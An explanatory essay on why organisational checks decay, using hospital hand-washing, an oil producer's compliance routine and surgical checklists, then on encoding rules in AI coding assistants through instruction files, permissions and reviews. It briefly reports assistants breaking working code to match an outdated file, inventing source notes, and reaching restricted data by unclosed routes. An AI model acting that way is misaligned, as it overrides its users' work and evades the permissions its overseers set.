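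Electronic monitoring avoids this kind of distraction. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units across 42 hospitals for three and a half years, after the units introduced badges that recorded whether each caregiver cleaned their hands. Because the units started at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, hand washing rose at once and kept improving until month 20. After three years it had fallen back to the level of the first month, and the researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

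After nine units stopped monitoring individuals, hand washing there fell below its level before the monitoring badges were introduced. Dai suggests in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* (Washington University in St. Louis) that fear of penalties had replaced caregivers' own motivation, so neither remained when monitoring stopped, but adds that the researchers had no data on the psychology. Staff might also have concluded that managers no longer cared about hand washing, or the nine units might have differed from the others.

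Years of monitoring apparently did not produce a habit or a norm strong enough to last without it. Workers without badges did not change their behaviour when monitoring began, so the improvement does not seem to have spread to them. Staats and colleagues reported at a 2015 conference that units with stronger norms of hand washing gained more from monitoring. But in their later article they describe these as units where compliance was already higher, which could reflect people's habits as much as their expectations of one another.

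Human observers may not have a lasting effect either. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared electronic records with human audits and found that being watched affected hand washing only for a limited time.

A firm that logged which sources its consultants opened could therefore expect them to open more sources, but only while the logging continued. The log would also be a weaker measure than the badges, because opening a page is only the start of checking a claim.

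### A compliance routine at Oilco

Figures like these show that people departed from a routine, but not what they did instead. Bertels and colleagues examined this over five years at a Canadian oil producer they call Oilco. They drew on 82 interviews, 13 site visits, four focus groups and the company's reports and newsletters.

Oilco had grown from a single loss-making plant into one of the largest producers in Alberta's oil sands, and its staff were proud of their ability to improvise. Bertels and colleagues identify two familiar ways of acting among them. One, which staff called "get 'er done", was to finish the job by sheer effort. The other was to "follow the leader", or do whatever the boss currently considered important. By the mid-2000s Oilco was breaching regulations, and investors wanted it to reduce its risks. In 2009 it began to adopt a compliance routine that its competitors already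 used.

The routine had eleven steps and depended on a database of every environmental, health and safety obligation. A compliance team would turn these obligations into tasks for named people. The group that designed and built new facilities would record its tasks in the database, then hand the database over to the people who would run the facilities. Supervisors would follow up overdue tasks, and auditors would make random checks.

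Oilco's culture shaped the routine before anyone performed it, which Bertels and colleagues call moulding. Senior leaders wanted the system as fast as possible, considered some competitors' versions too bureaucratic, and had their own built. The compliance team concentrated on getting tasks into the database, did not search for past commitments, and left the design group to work out its own part. The software let people mark their own tasks as complete, whereas at a company where one manager had worked before, a task stayed open until a supervisor confirmed it. Oilco's haste may have helped in one way, since its incomplete list of obligations survived, while another company's attempt to build a complete one collapsed within six months.

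The design group was supposed to use the database throughout each project. Instead, its managers copied the relevant obligations into spreadsheets, worked from those, and put the results back into the database at handover. Until then, colleagues could not see their progress, and a change in the database would not reach the spreadsheets. Restoring the data at the end let the next step go ahead and protected the workaround from scrutiny, which Bertels and colleagues call shielding. It worked so well that a member of the compliance team described the spreadsheets as "very aligned" with the official process.

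Some operations staff, more crudely, marked all their tasks for the next twelve months as complete at the start of the year. They failed to hide this, and the compliance team changed the software to alert senior leaders to any task closed more than 90 days early.

Other employees tried to follow the routine but depended on colleagues who would not cooperate. The compliance team needed operations staff to help define tasks and take responsibility for them, but many of those staff preferred to get on with what they saw as their real work. Under pressure to show progress, the team entered the tasks anyway. At one site, it listed one director's name beside 500 of the 750 tasks. When the director protested that nobody could handle so many, the team replied that it had finished. Another manager said a task could be gibberish without anyone noticing. Bertels and colleagues call this shoring, because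 the team did extra work to hold up a routine that others were not performing, though this mostly preserved the routine's appearance.

One site, Northsite, did much better with the same software. Its managers went through each obligation and decided who should do what and how often. They spent more time on site, tied managers' bonuses to the share of overdue tasks, and made it clear that safety managers could shut down operations. Bertels and colleagues saw staff there perform the routine much as its designers had intended. A compliance inspection found two small problems, whereas similar sites would normally have had a long list.

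Northsite's success relied heavily on its leaders. An executive vice president personally contacted the people involved in every breach and copied in all their superiors. The study does not cover Northsite after these leaders left, but Knott's franchise results suggest the routine might then have weakened.

A close equivalent of the design group's spreadsheets would be source notes that a consultant fills in an hour before release, after writing the whole report without them. People at Oilco had to work to conceal a gap, whereas an AI assistant could produce forty plausible notes in seconds. But Oilco's sites were hundreds of kilometres from headquarters, and people who shared a job on different shifts barely met. The eight consultants talk every day, so they have a better chance of noticing that a colleague never opens the sources.

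### How exceptions become normal

Oilco's design group started using spreadsheets as a stopgap because the database was not ready. It kept using them afterwards, and colleagues came to see them as the group's normal way of complying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Those flights had returned safely, and people at NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, largely through official reviews rather than by hiding the problem.

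Repeated exceptions could lower the consultants' norm in the same way. The first may have a good reason, such as an urgent deadline, but it sets a precedent, so the next exception needs less justification. Newcomers may never learn that the practice began as an exception.

A run of good results is poor evidence that skipping a check is safe. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, about a third of unchecked forty-claim reports contained an error. If clients complained about one in ten of the faulty reports, the consultants would have about a 71% chance of receiving no complaints after releasing ten unchecked reports, even though on average more than three of the ten would contain an error.

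Some exceptions deserve to become the rule, as loan restructuring did at the Mexican lender Canales studied. Howard-Grenville makes a similar point about Oilco in an article from Cambridge Judge Business School. Shielding can do harm if it hides the loss of an essential step, but it can also be a creative response to paperwork that serves no purpose. The consultants could find out whether the step was essential by having someone check a sample of the reports that skipped it.

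### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams use a checklist to make sure they have taken basic precautions, such as confirming the patient's identity. The World Health Organization published one in 2008. In the eight hospitals that first tried it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*. Complications fell from 11% to 7%, even though staff did not complete every item. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture caused the improvement.

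Ontario later made checklists mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one as large as in the original eight hospitals.

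Hospitals may have completed the checklist form without carrying out the steps on it. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as fully as they reported. Someone can tick the box for the patient's identity in a second, but the step protects the patient only if the team stops to listen and somebody is willing to speak up. Managers who count only completed forms give staff a reason to tick the boxes but no extra reason to have the conversation.

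The evidence for team training as a remedy is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies of the checklist. One American programme combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching, and covered 6,935 cases. Neither deaths (0.9% before, 1.0% after) nor wound infections (3.13% before, 2.96% after) changed significantly. Infections after colorectal surgery fell significantly, from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the researchers compared seven specialties, and seven independent comparisons have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. A British study of 965 orthopaedic cases, where staff had a training video and group sessions, found small improvements that could also have been due to chance.

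Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the original hospitals' rate after it, so a checklist had less room to reduce it. These studies therefore do not show that training works and mandates fail. There is better evidence that how a team communicates affects whether it can adopt a new routine. In a 2001 study by Edmondson and colleagues, which Bertels and colleagues cite, surgeons who deliberately changed their teams' status hierarchy and communication succeeded in introducing a new form of heart surgery, while those who continued to act as "captain of the ship" did not.

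Like a surgical team, the consultants are looking for errors that most cases do not contain, and they too could end up filling in the forms without doing the checks. But a surgical team goes through its checklist together, so everyone can hear whether a question received a real answer. An author usually checks sources alone, and colleagues see only the notes.

### Making a check outlast its founders

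Reinforcement has the best evidence, since compliance fell when franchisors and hospitals withdrew it. It can come from colleagues as well as managers. *What Regulators Need to Know About Organizational Culture* (Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren, 2015) describes a salesperson at the department store Nordstrom who scolded a colleague for not trying hard enough to find a customer's shoes. If the consultants take turns reviewing source notes, someone will still ask about missing ones after one person leaves. Howard-Grenville and colleagues warn that people easily return to familiar patterns of action, so the consultants would have to keep the reviews going.

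Reviewers also need to see the sources behind the completed notes. Suppose one note in five cites a source that does not support the claim. A colleague who checks five random notes against their sources has about a 67% chance of finding at least one faulty note. At five minutes per note, this takes 25 minutes, compared with 200 for the whole report. Authors who know that a colleague may open any source have less reason to let the assistant invent the notes.

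Newcomers learn whatever their teachers care about, which may not be the safeguard's purpose. Bertels and colleagues cite a study by Bruns (2009) in which university microbiologists training new researchers in safety emphasised protecting the experiments over protecting the people. The consultants could give each recruit an old draft containing an error the team had once missed and ask them to find it. This would give newcomers something like the experience that persuaded the founders to start checking. None of the studies here tested such an exercise.

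A check is also unlikely to last if one person does most of the work, as the director with 500 tasks was supposed to. Checking forty reports a quarter at 200 minutes each would take one careful consultant about 133 hours, or about 17 hours each if all eight shared the work. A lighter check that everyone accepts may achieve more than a thorough one that most people avoid. When the American bank Banc One acquired other banks, it sometimes gave up some precision in its routines to win the cooperation of the acquired banks' staff.

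However, a lack of complaints does not mean that the arrangement works. Bertels and colleagues saw no open or hidden conflict at Oilco. People there accepted one another's departures from the routine, which the researchers call a "cultural truce". Unlike the truces Nelson and Winter described, it did not depend on suppressing a conflict of interests. The consultants could likewise be content with a check that nobody performs properly.

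Repair depends on people admitting that a check has failed. Howard-Grenville and colleagues describe "just cultures", in which organisations encourage staff to report errors and do not punish honest mistakes, but do not tolerate serious negligence or deliberate violations. In such a culture, a consultant who had missed a false price would have less reason to hide it. The repair also has to address why the check failed. Oilco's new software flagged tasks that staff closed more than 90 days early, so they could still avoid the flag by closing tasks 89 days early. The software also did nothing about the complaint that recording each small task was like "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer".

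## What changes when the rule is written into the assistant?

People have to keep reinforcing a check, and the people who do so eventually leave. An AI assistant can read the same written rule before every task, whoever is using it. The eight consultants could give theirs a standing instruction to put a source beside every factual claim. If it always complied, no author would have to remember the rule, and a newcomer's first draft would be sourced as fully as a founder's. But in recent studies, coding assistants ignored many written instructions and kept following others that had become wrong.

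### Four places to put a rule

Most of the evidence comes from coding assistants, because many software projects are public. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) explains that human contributors learn a project's norms when others review their work, but a coding assistant often starts a task without that history. Projects therefore write their norms in a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the assistant loads at the start of a session.

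According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code receives an instruction file as a user message and tries to follow it, but is not guaranteed to do so, especially if the instructions are vague or conflict. An organisation can install its own file on every machine and make the assistant leave out project and personal files at launch, but this still doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow the organisation's instructions.

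Permissions work differently from written instructions because they do not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. When Xu and Wu (2026) tested Claude Code in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, for example, they let it run Python programs and tests but blocked the usual commands for installing packages. A team can also require review by having the software hold work until a colleague approves it.

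| Where the rule is | Who can usually change it | Advises or blocks | What can happen when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's instruction file | Anyone who can edit the team's files | Advises | The assistant leaves out a step, and nobody knows unless someone looks |
| Organisation-wide setting | An administrator | Advises if it supplies text, blocks if it turns a feature off | Every team gets the same mistake and has to wait for the administrator to correct it |
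| Restricted permission | An administrator, or the user on a personal machine | Blocks | The assistant cannot do legitimate work, or reaches the data by a route nobody thought to close |
| Required review before release | Whoever runs the release process | Blocks until someone approves | The reviewer approves without looking, or people send the work another way |

An instruction file can also stop working without warning. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md file of any kind. According to the handbook, adding a private CLAUDE.local.md file to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops the assistant from reading the shared instructions. A consultant who only wanted to record a preference for short paragraphs could lose the team's rule about sources this way.

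### Do assistants follow the file?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from public projects against the code that assistants later wrote there. For each instruction, a small program examined every relevant commit (a saved set of changes). The assistants followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 8.3% some of the time, and 37.3% never.

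Some of this pattern arises because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still followed either every time or never. If this also holds for reports, the consultants could learn from a handful of drafts whether their assistant follows a particular instruction. They would need to watch a colleague for much longer to learn the same thing, because people's compliance varies with workload and mood.

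The measurements were rough. A language model wrote the checking programs, and when a researcher inspected 94 of them, only 67 tested what they were meant to. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which made compliance look too low. Many programs also reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues filtered out commits that touched no relevant files, but any they missed made compliance look too high.

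They also had to leave out instructions that no program could verify from the finished code. For example, "run the linter" tells the assistant to use a tool that looks for likely mistakes, but the code does not show whether the assistant ran it. The consultants' instruction has the same weakness, because a note beside a claim does not show that the assistant opened the source.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested one trivial instruction in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The assistant had to begin every function, a self-contained block of code, with the comment "@tracked". McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted it. None of these made a detectable difference to how well the assistant followed the instruction. The evidence that length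 and contradiction don't matter is fairly strong, but for position and number of files the experiment only failed to find an effect.

Compliance did fall within sessions. Each further function lowered the odds that the assistant would add the comment by about 5.6% on average. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, but at a steady average rate, an assistant that complied 90% of the time on its first function would comply about 79% of the time on its sixteenth. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. It still suggests that a reviewer who samples only the first page of a long report could overlook most of the missing notes.

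### An instruction that has become wrong

Teams often write an instruction file and never update it. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after they were first saved. Files in active projects can also go out of date. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of a programming library, an instruction file for AI assistants still listed version 18 for 13 days.

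Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to add a feature to each. The assistants followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In one reply it described the existing code as going against the file, as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to match the file, which broke the project's own tests in 17 cases.

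Xu and Wu attribute this to how developers train models to rank the user's instructions above text found while using a tool, so that a malicious web page cannot take control of the assistant. The instruction file counts as an instruction, so it ranks above the code, which the assistant finds while using a tool. The same ranking could lead the consultants' assistant to use last year's day rates from its instruction file, even after it had opened the current price list.

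Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file almost reversed the result. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The assistants then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

The file was the outdated source in every one of these projects, but a team's practice can also go wrong. If the consultants told their assistant to follow recent reports over the written rule when the two differed, and authors had begun to leave out sources, the assistant would leave them out too, and the lapse would become the rule. Always following the file, however, preserves rules that have lost their purpose. The consultants might do better to ask the assistant to report the conflict and let them decide, although Xu and Wu did not test that part of the sentence on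 its own.

### How software shapes a routine from within

Pentland and Feldman had warned against designing artefacts and hoping for patterns of action. D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, accepts that a written procedure is not the routine, but argues that artefacts do much more than guide people from outside. They contain the assumptions and interests of the people who made them, which she calls inscriptions. In one of her studies, a manufacturer's software classified the parts of a product in the way that suited its design engineers, which clashed with how the production engineers saw the product.

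People can usually find a way round software, but D'Adderio gives four reasons why they seldom do. They get used to the software's assumptions and stop questioning them. Colleagues may be unable to use work done outside it. The software also makes workarounds easier to see, and changing it takes time and skills that people often lack. She calls this the "power of default".

In her account, a procedure and the work it describes keep adjusting to each other. Framing brings what people do closer to the procedure. Overflowing takes it further away, and people may then revise the procedure and start again. The consultants' instruction would probably frame their work at first. An author who had never cared about sources would receive a draft with a note beside each claim, and would find it easier to keep the notes than to remove them. The first overflow might come when a report relies on interviews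 with people who did not want to be named.

The people who build a tool also shape the routine before anyone uses it. In four case studies, Juell-Skielse, Askenas and Hjalmarsson Jordanius (2025, *Design Affordances of Generative AI in Routines*) found that developers came to understand generative AI's capabilities by different paths, which influenced how they designed it into routines. The researchers left the question of how people then carried out those routines to later research.

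D'Adderio also argues that rules become more stable and durable once they are part of software. This describes a locked folder well but an instruction file less well, because anyone on the team can edit the file and a model has to interpret it.

Suppose the vendor replaces the model while the consultants keep the same instruction. The old version put a source beside every forecast, but the new one classes forecasts as opinions and gives no source for them. A consultant who reread the instruction file would find nothing wrong with it. Nelson and Winter could treat the new model as a change of equipment, which often disturbs a routine. On Feldman and Pentland's account, what the consultants do next matters, because if nobody objects, the team may also stop counting forecasts as factual claims. On D'Adderio's account, they might not object because they have got used to the assistant deciding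 what needs a source, and may no longer think of this as a decision.

New versions can surprise people in other ways. In some of McMillan's sessions, the newest of three models replied to the task with a clarifying question and wrote no code. That model ran on a newer version of Claude Code, so the model may not have been the only cause. A question can be the best response to a vague instruction, but a consultant who left the assistant to work overnight would find no draft in the morning.

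### The assistant's own discretion

The consultants' rule requires someone to decide what counts as a factual claim. Writing the rule into the assistant leaves much of that decision to the assistant, whose judgement comes largely from training. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied where such judgement enters in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Developers often train models on people's choices between two possible answers. Even when people have a list of principles to guide them, the principles may conflict or favour neither answer, and whoever chooses in those cases is exercising discretion.

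Buyl and colleagues propose three measures. Arbitrariness is how often a judge rejects the answer that the principles agree on. Supremacy shows which of two conflicting principles, c and d, a judge prefers:

S(c over d) = P(the judge's choice agrees with c | c and d favour different answers).

Discrepancy compares how two judges rank all the principles. It is 0% if the rankings are identical and 100% if one is the reverse of the other.

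They applied these measures to two public datasets of people's choices, using 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of cases. The table gives results for the human judges and some of the models. Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then use it to train a language model.

| Judge | Arbitrariness, Anthropic's HH dataset | Arbitrariness, PKU dataset | Discrepancy with people, HH | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
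|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward model ranked the principles much as people did, but the language model trained with it did not. Human judgement can therefore get lost between the training data and the finished assistant.

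"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human results, because neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it. People who rejected the "right" answer may have had good reasons that were not among the 21 principles. Another model, GPT-4o, decided which answer each principle favoured, and its judgements could be wrong. The language models are also old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to their successors.

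The measure of supremacy could still help the consultants test a new version of the assistant. Suppose they have told it to give a source for every claim and to keep reports under ten pages, and it cannot do both in any of 20 test drafts. If the old version kept the sources in 18 and the new one keeps them in 11, the supremacy of sources over brevity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.55, though nobody has edited either instruction.

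Vendors increasingly want models to use such judgement. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". They should still do what people intend and accept human oversight. An assistant that did this well might give a source for a forecast even if the consultants had never mentioned forecasts. It might also decide that a note was unnecessary when they wanted one.

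The German trade publication KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and that style should now depend more on users' preferences. A team that relied on the old defaults and never wrote down its own could see its drafts change. The timing is unclear because OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

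The practical change may also be small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Hard cases are where the consultants would most need to predict what their assistant will do.

### Eight assistants with eight memories

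An assistant that remembers its user's preferences creates a different problem for a shared norm. If each consultant has one, the author who dislikes source notes may soon receive drafts without them, while a colleague's assistant learns to add two per claim. The eight habits the team had before the norm could then return, and the assistants would keep them in place.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated how personal assistants might affect a society whose norms are changing. Each of 1,000 users has a set of values and an assistant with its own model of those values. The users learn from their surroundings and from one another, but each assistant's model is partly out of date, and the assistant pulls its user back towards that model.

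For one user and one assistant, with norms changing at a constant speed, the mathematics is simple. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its model of the user, and w the speed at which the user learns from the surroundings. In the long run, the user is this many time steps behind the current norm:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w).

With the researchers' standard values of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps, and with an α of 0.5 it would be 120. An assistant that updates faster adds less to the lag. Raising λ to 0.5 while leaving α at 0.1 reduces the lag to 24 steps.

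In the model, users whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly after a sudden large change in norms, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed out of step. The strongly influenced users also kept using their assistants heavily. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their own values, and these users' assistants still did, even though both were out of step with the new norms.

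The result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The simulated assistant can pull its user only towards the past, but a real one could tell the consultant that the team changed its rule on Monday. The model also treats the new norm as better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change can sometimes be morally necessary. If the consultants were drifting towards careless work, an assistant that kept to last year's habits would slow their decline.

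The simulation better supports the narrower worry that when a team changes a rule, an assistant that has learned from months of its user's choices may keep producing work in the old way. The user may find this comfortable. A shared instruction file at least gives the consultants one place to make the change, though they would have to check that it overrides what each assistant remembers.

### Consistency and inertia

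A built-in rule is most valuable when it is correct and the assistant follows it. In the earlier example, eight consultants with different habits together checked about 59% of their reports. An assistant that added source notes to 95% of drafts would make the notes far more regular, and that rate would not fall when a careful author left. Colleagues would still have to open some of the sources, but they would know where to look.

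The same consistency makes a bad rule harder to notice. Suppose the consultants' instruction file tells the assistant to convert foreign prices at a fixed exchange rate, which made sense until the rate moved sharply. If the eight authors did their own conversions, and each independently had a 60% chance of sticking to the old rate, the chance that all eight would do so is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Somebody's figures would almost certainly differ from the others', and a colleague might ask why. If the assistant does every conversion, all the reports use the old rate, so there is no discrepancy to alert anyone to the error.

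D'Adderio's reasons why people seldom bypass software also explain why such a rule could last. The consultants who chose the fixed rate may have left, and their successors may never have opened the instruction file. Even then, the rule would stay in force until somebody removed it from the file, without anyone having to defend it as they would a truce.

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions, which helps in deciding what to put in the file. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" describes the code and becomes false when the code changes. For the consultants, "put a source beside every claim" is a rule, but the exchange rate is a description that the assistant should look up each time. When a rule belongs in the file, the consultants could add the reason for it and the name of someone who will review it. A newcomer who reads that the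 team began tracing claims because the assistant invented sources can at least ask whether it still does.

Teams should enforce some rules with a block rather than an instruction. For example, keeping the payroll file in a folder the assistant cannot open is safer than telling the assistant not to read it. Neither method works well for judging whether an unusual source is good enough, because a block would stop too much and an instruction would leave the decision to the assistant.

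The consultants would also need to test their instructions whenever the model changes. Suppose the old version adds the notes to 95% of drafts and a new one does so in only 60%. If they produced ten test drafts after each update and investigated whenever two or more lacked notes, they would catch the worse version about 95% of the time. They would also investigate after about 9% of the updates that left the rate at 95%. But somebody has to notice each update and run the test, and if only one enthusiast does this, the testing will probably stop when that person leaves.
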